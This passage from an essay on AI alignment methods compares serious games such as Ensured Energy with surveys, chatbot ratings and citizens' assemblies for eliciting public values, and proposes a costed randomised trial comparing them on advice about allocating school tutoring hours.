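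The energy game Ensured Energy may eventually provide a better case. Simpson, Jones and colleagues (*Ensured Energy*, 2025) placed the game inside a Swiss population survey, so they can link a person's play to their survey answers. Their first findings are about who played and how engaged they were. They conclude that a serious game can attract people from diverse groups, but that it is hard to make one both realistic and entertaining.

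Researchers have compared other methods more directly. Participants in PRISM said how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them, then rated the same qualities in real conversations with chatbots, and the two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Since even two ways of asking the same people can give different answers, a difference between the results of a game and a survey wouldn't by itself show which was wrong.

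Klingefjord and colleagues compared their moral graph with the voting method behind Collective Constitutional AI, using equivalent samples of Americans. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy, such as whether participants trusted the process. This is encouraging for methods that ask people for their reasons, but the researchers were testing their own method. An interview may also make people feel heard regardless of how their answers are used.

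### Where games might do better

Games can reach people who would never answer a council's consultation. The survey in SMITE got more than 2,000 complete responses from people who had opened the game to play. A typical citizens' assembly has about a hundred members, all willing to give up several weekends. But each game's players are a skewed sample of the public, so this advantage depends on using many games or correcting well for the skew.

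The better argument for games is that players have to deal with the consequences of their choices, whereas it is easy to support renewable energy in a questionnaire. In Ensured Energy, the player runs the Swiss energy system until 2050 and has to meet demand in both summer and winter on each of ten turns. A new reservoir takes six turns to build, borrowed money has to be paid back with interest, and a cold spell can raise demand without warning. Players can also try to pass policies, which the public may reject. Someone who still chooses renewables under these conditions has given a better-informed answer than someone who only answered a survey question.

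However, the designers chose the game's numbers. A policy to speed up wind farms has a 60% chance of acceptance before any campaigning, so a player who avoids it may be avoiding the risk of defeat. Simpson and colleagues also tell some players to concentrate on keeping up the supply and others to manage the move to renewables, and they rank scores on a leaderboard. Comparing players with different instructions would show how much the instructions affect their behaviour.

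Games may also be useful for training AI agents, which carry out long tasks on people's behalf. A rating of one reply gives developers little information about how an agent should act over twenty steps, some of which rule out later options. A game with several turns can record people's judgements about a series of actions, though developers could also ask people to rate recordings of an agent at work.

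### Where the alternatives are stronger

A large advantage of ratings is that people judge the kind of output the developer will train the model to produce. Participants rate advice about tutoring directly, so nobody has to guess whether their views about burning buildings carry over to it. Community Alignment and CoVal also include participants' reasons, which answers much of the old objection that ratings don't show why people gave them.

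Citizens' assemblies give their members information, time, a chance to hear someone who disagrees, and the option to ask for another expert. A game player with thirty seconds to answer has none of these. These advantages matter most on subjects where people have no settled view, which probably includes most questions about AI.

The main weakness of ratings is that people judge each reply in isolation. For example, OpenAI admits that its participants could approve of erotica without considering children's safety. A game or a public budget can make people weigh such concerns against each other. For a chatbot's everyday replies, ratings with reasons seem the better choice at present. Games look most promising for the narrower purpose of letting people try out a difficult trade-off before they are asked what an AI system should do about it.

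### A fair trial

A trial could test that claim fairly cheaply. The issue might be how an AI assistant should advise schools on sharing out tutoring hours. The researchers would recruit one pool of adults, ideally from a random sample, and assign each person at random to one of four groups:

- **Game.** The player runs a school for six terms, divides the tutoring hours each term and sees how the pupils get on.
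- **Plain survey.** The respondent answers questions about the same choices.
- **Informed survey.** The respondent first reads the facts that the game would have shown, then answers the same questions.
- **Ratings.** The participant ranks an assistant's replies to head teachers who ask for advice, and explains each ranking.

The informed survey matters because a game gives players information as well as something to do. If the game beat only the plain survey, a page of text might have worked just as well.

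Every group should have the same budget, including the cost of building the materials. The figures below are invented, except for the rate of £9 an hour, which comes from PRISM.

| Group | Budget | Set-up | Time and pay per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | £40,000 | £25,000 | 40 minutes, £6.00 | 2,500 |
| Plain survey | £40,000 | £2,000 | 20 minutes, £3.00 | 12,667 |
| Informed survey | £40,000 | £4,000 | 30 minutes, £4.50 | 8,000 |
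| Ratings | £40,000 | £8,000 | 70 minutes, £10.50 | 3,048 |

The survey gets five times as many people as the game, and the researchers should count that as an advantage. But the game's set-up cost would fall to 10p per player if 250,000 people eventually played it, so they should also compare equal numbers of survey respondents and players.

They would publish three outcomes, and how they will measure them, before anyone takes part.

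**Prediction of later choices.** Two weeks later, everyone would get the same new task in a format that none of the groups had practised, such as dividing a donation between two tutoring charities. The researchers would carry out some of these decisions with real money. They would predict each person's choice from the record of their earlier session, and compare the accuracy with that of guessing the most common choice or predicting from a stranger's record. With about 1,500 people in each group and one choice per person, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two groups when accuracy is around 60%.

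Asking people whether they liked taking part doesn't show whether a method captured their values. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped to design AI agents that would represent their views on household energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, but a separate check found mixed agreement between the agents and the people, and the agents were more alike and more decisive. Fell argues that taking part can itself create too much trust. The sample is tiny, but researchers could easily guard against this risk by showing each participant two unlabelled summaries, one based on their own record and one on a stranger's, and asking which one an AI system should follow. If people chose the stranger's about half the time, the method would have captured little about them.

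**Change in a trained model.** The researchers would fine-tune a copy of the same open model on each group's data, and one more copy on unrelated text, using the same amount of computing for each. Parents, pupils and teachers who had not taken part before would then judge the copies' advice without knowing which copy wrote it. The copy trained on ratings would have an advantage, because its data already consist of advice to head teachers. Half the test requests should therefore come from another subject, such as hospital waiting lists, to test which copies learned something more general. The researchers would also repeat the usual safety tests on every copy.

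Dropout could invalidate the comparison between games and surveys. If 72% of participants finish the game and 93% finish the survey, comparing only those who finish would favour whichever method lost more careless or uninterested people. The follow-up should therefore include everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they finished, and count a missing record as a failed prediction.

An assembly would be hard to include in the trial because the same £40,000 would pay for few members, and they would influence each other's views. A small assembly could instead meet afterwards, look at where the four groups disagreed, and recommend what the assistant should do in those cases.

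The trial wouldn't test whether games reach more people either, because the researchers would recruit everyone in the same way. To test that, they could write to 10,000 random addresses, inviting half to play a game and half to answer a survey, and see who replied. The game might get more replies but still produce a less representative sample if most of the extra replies came from young men.
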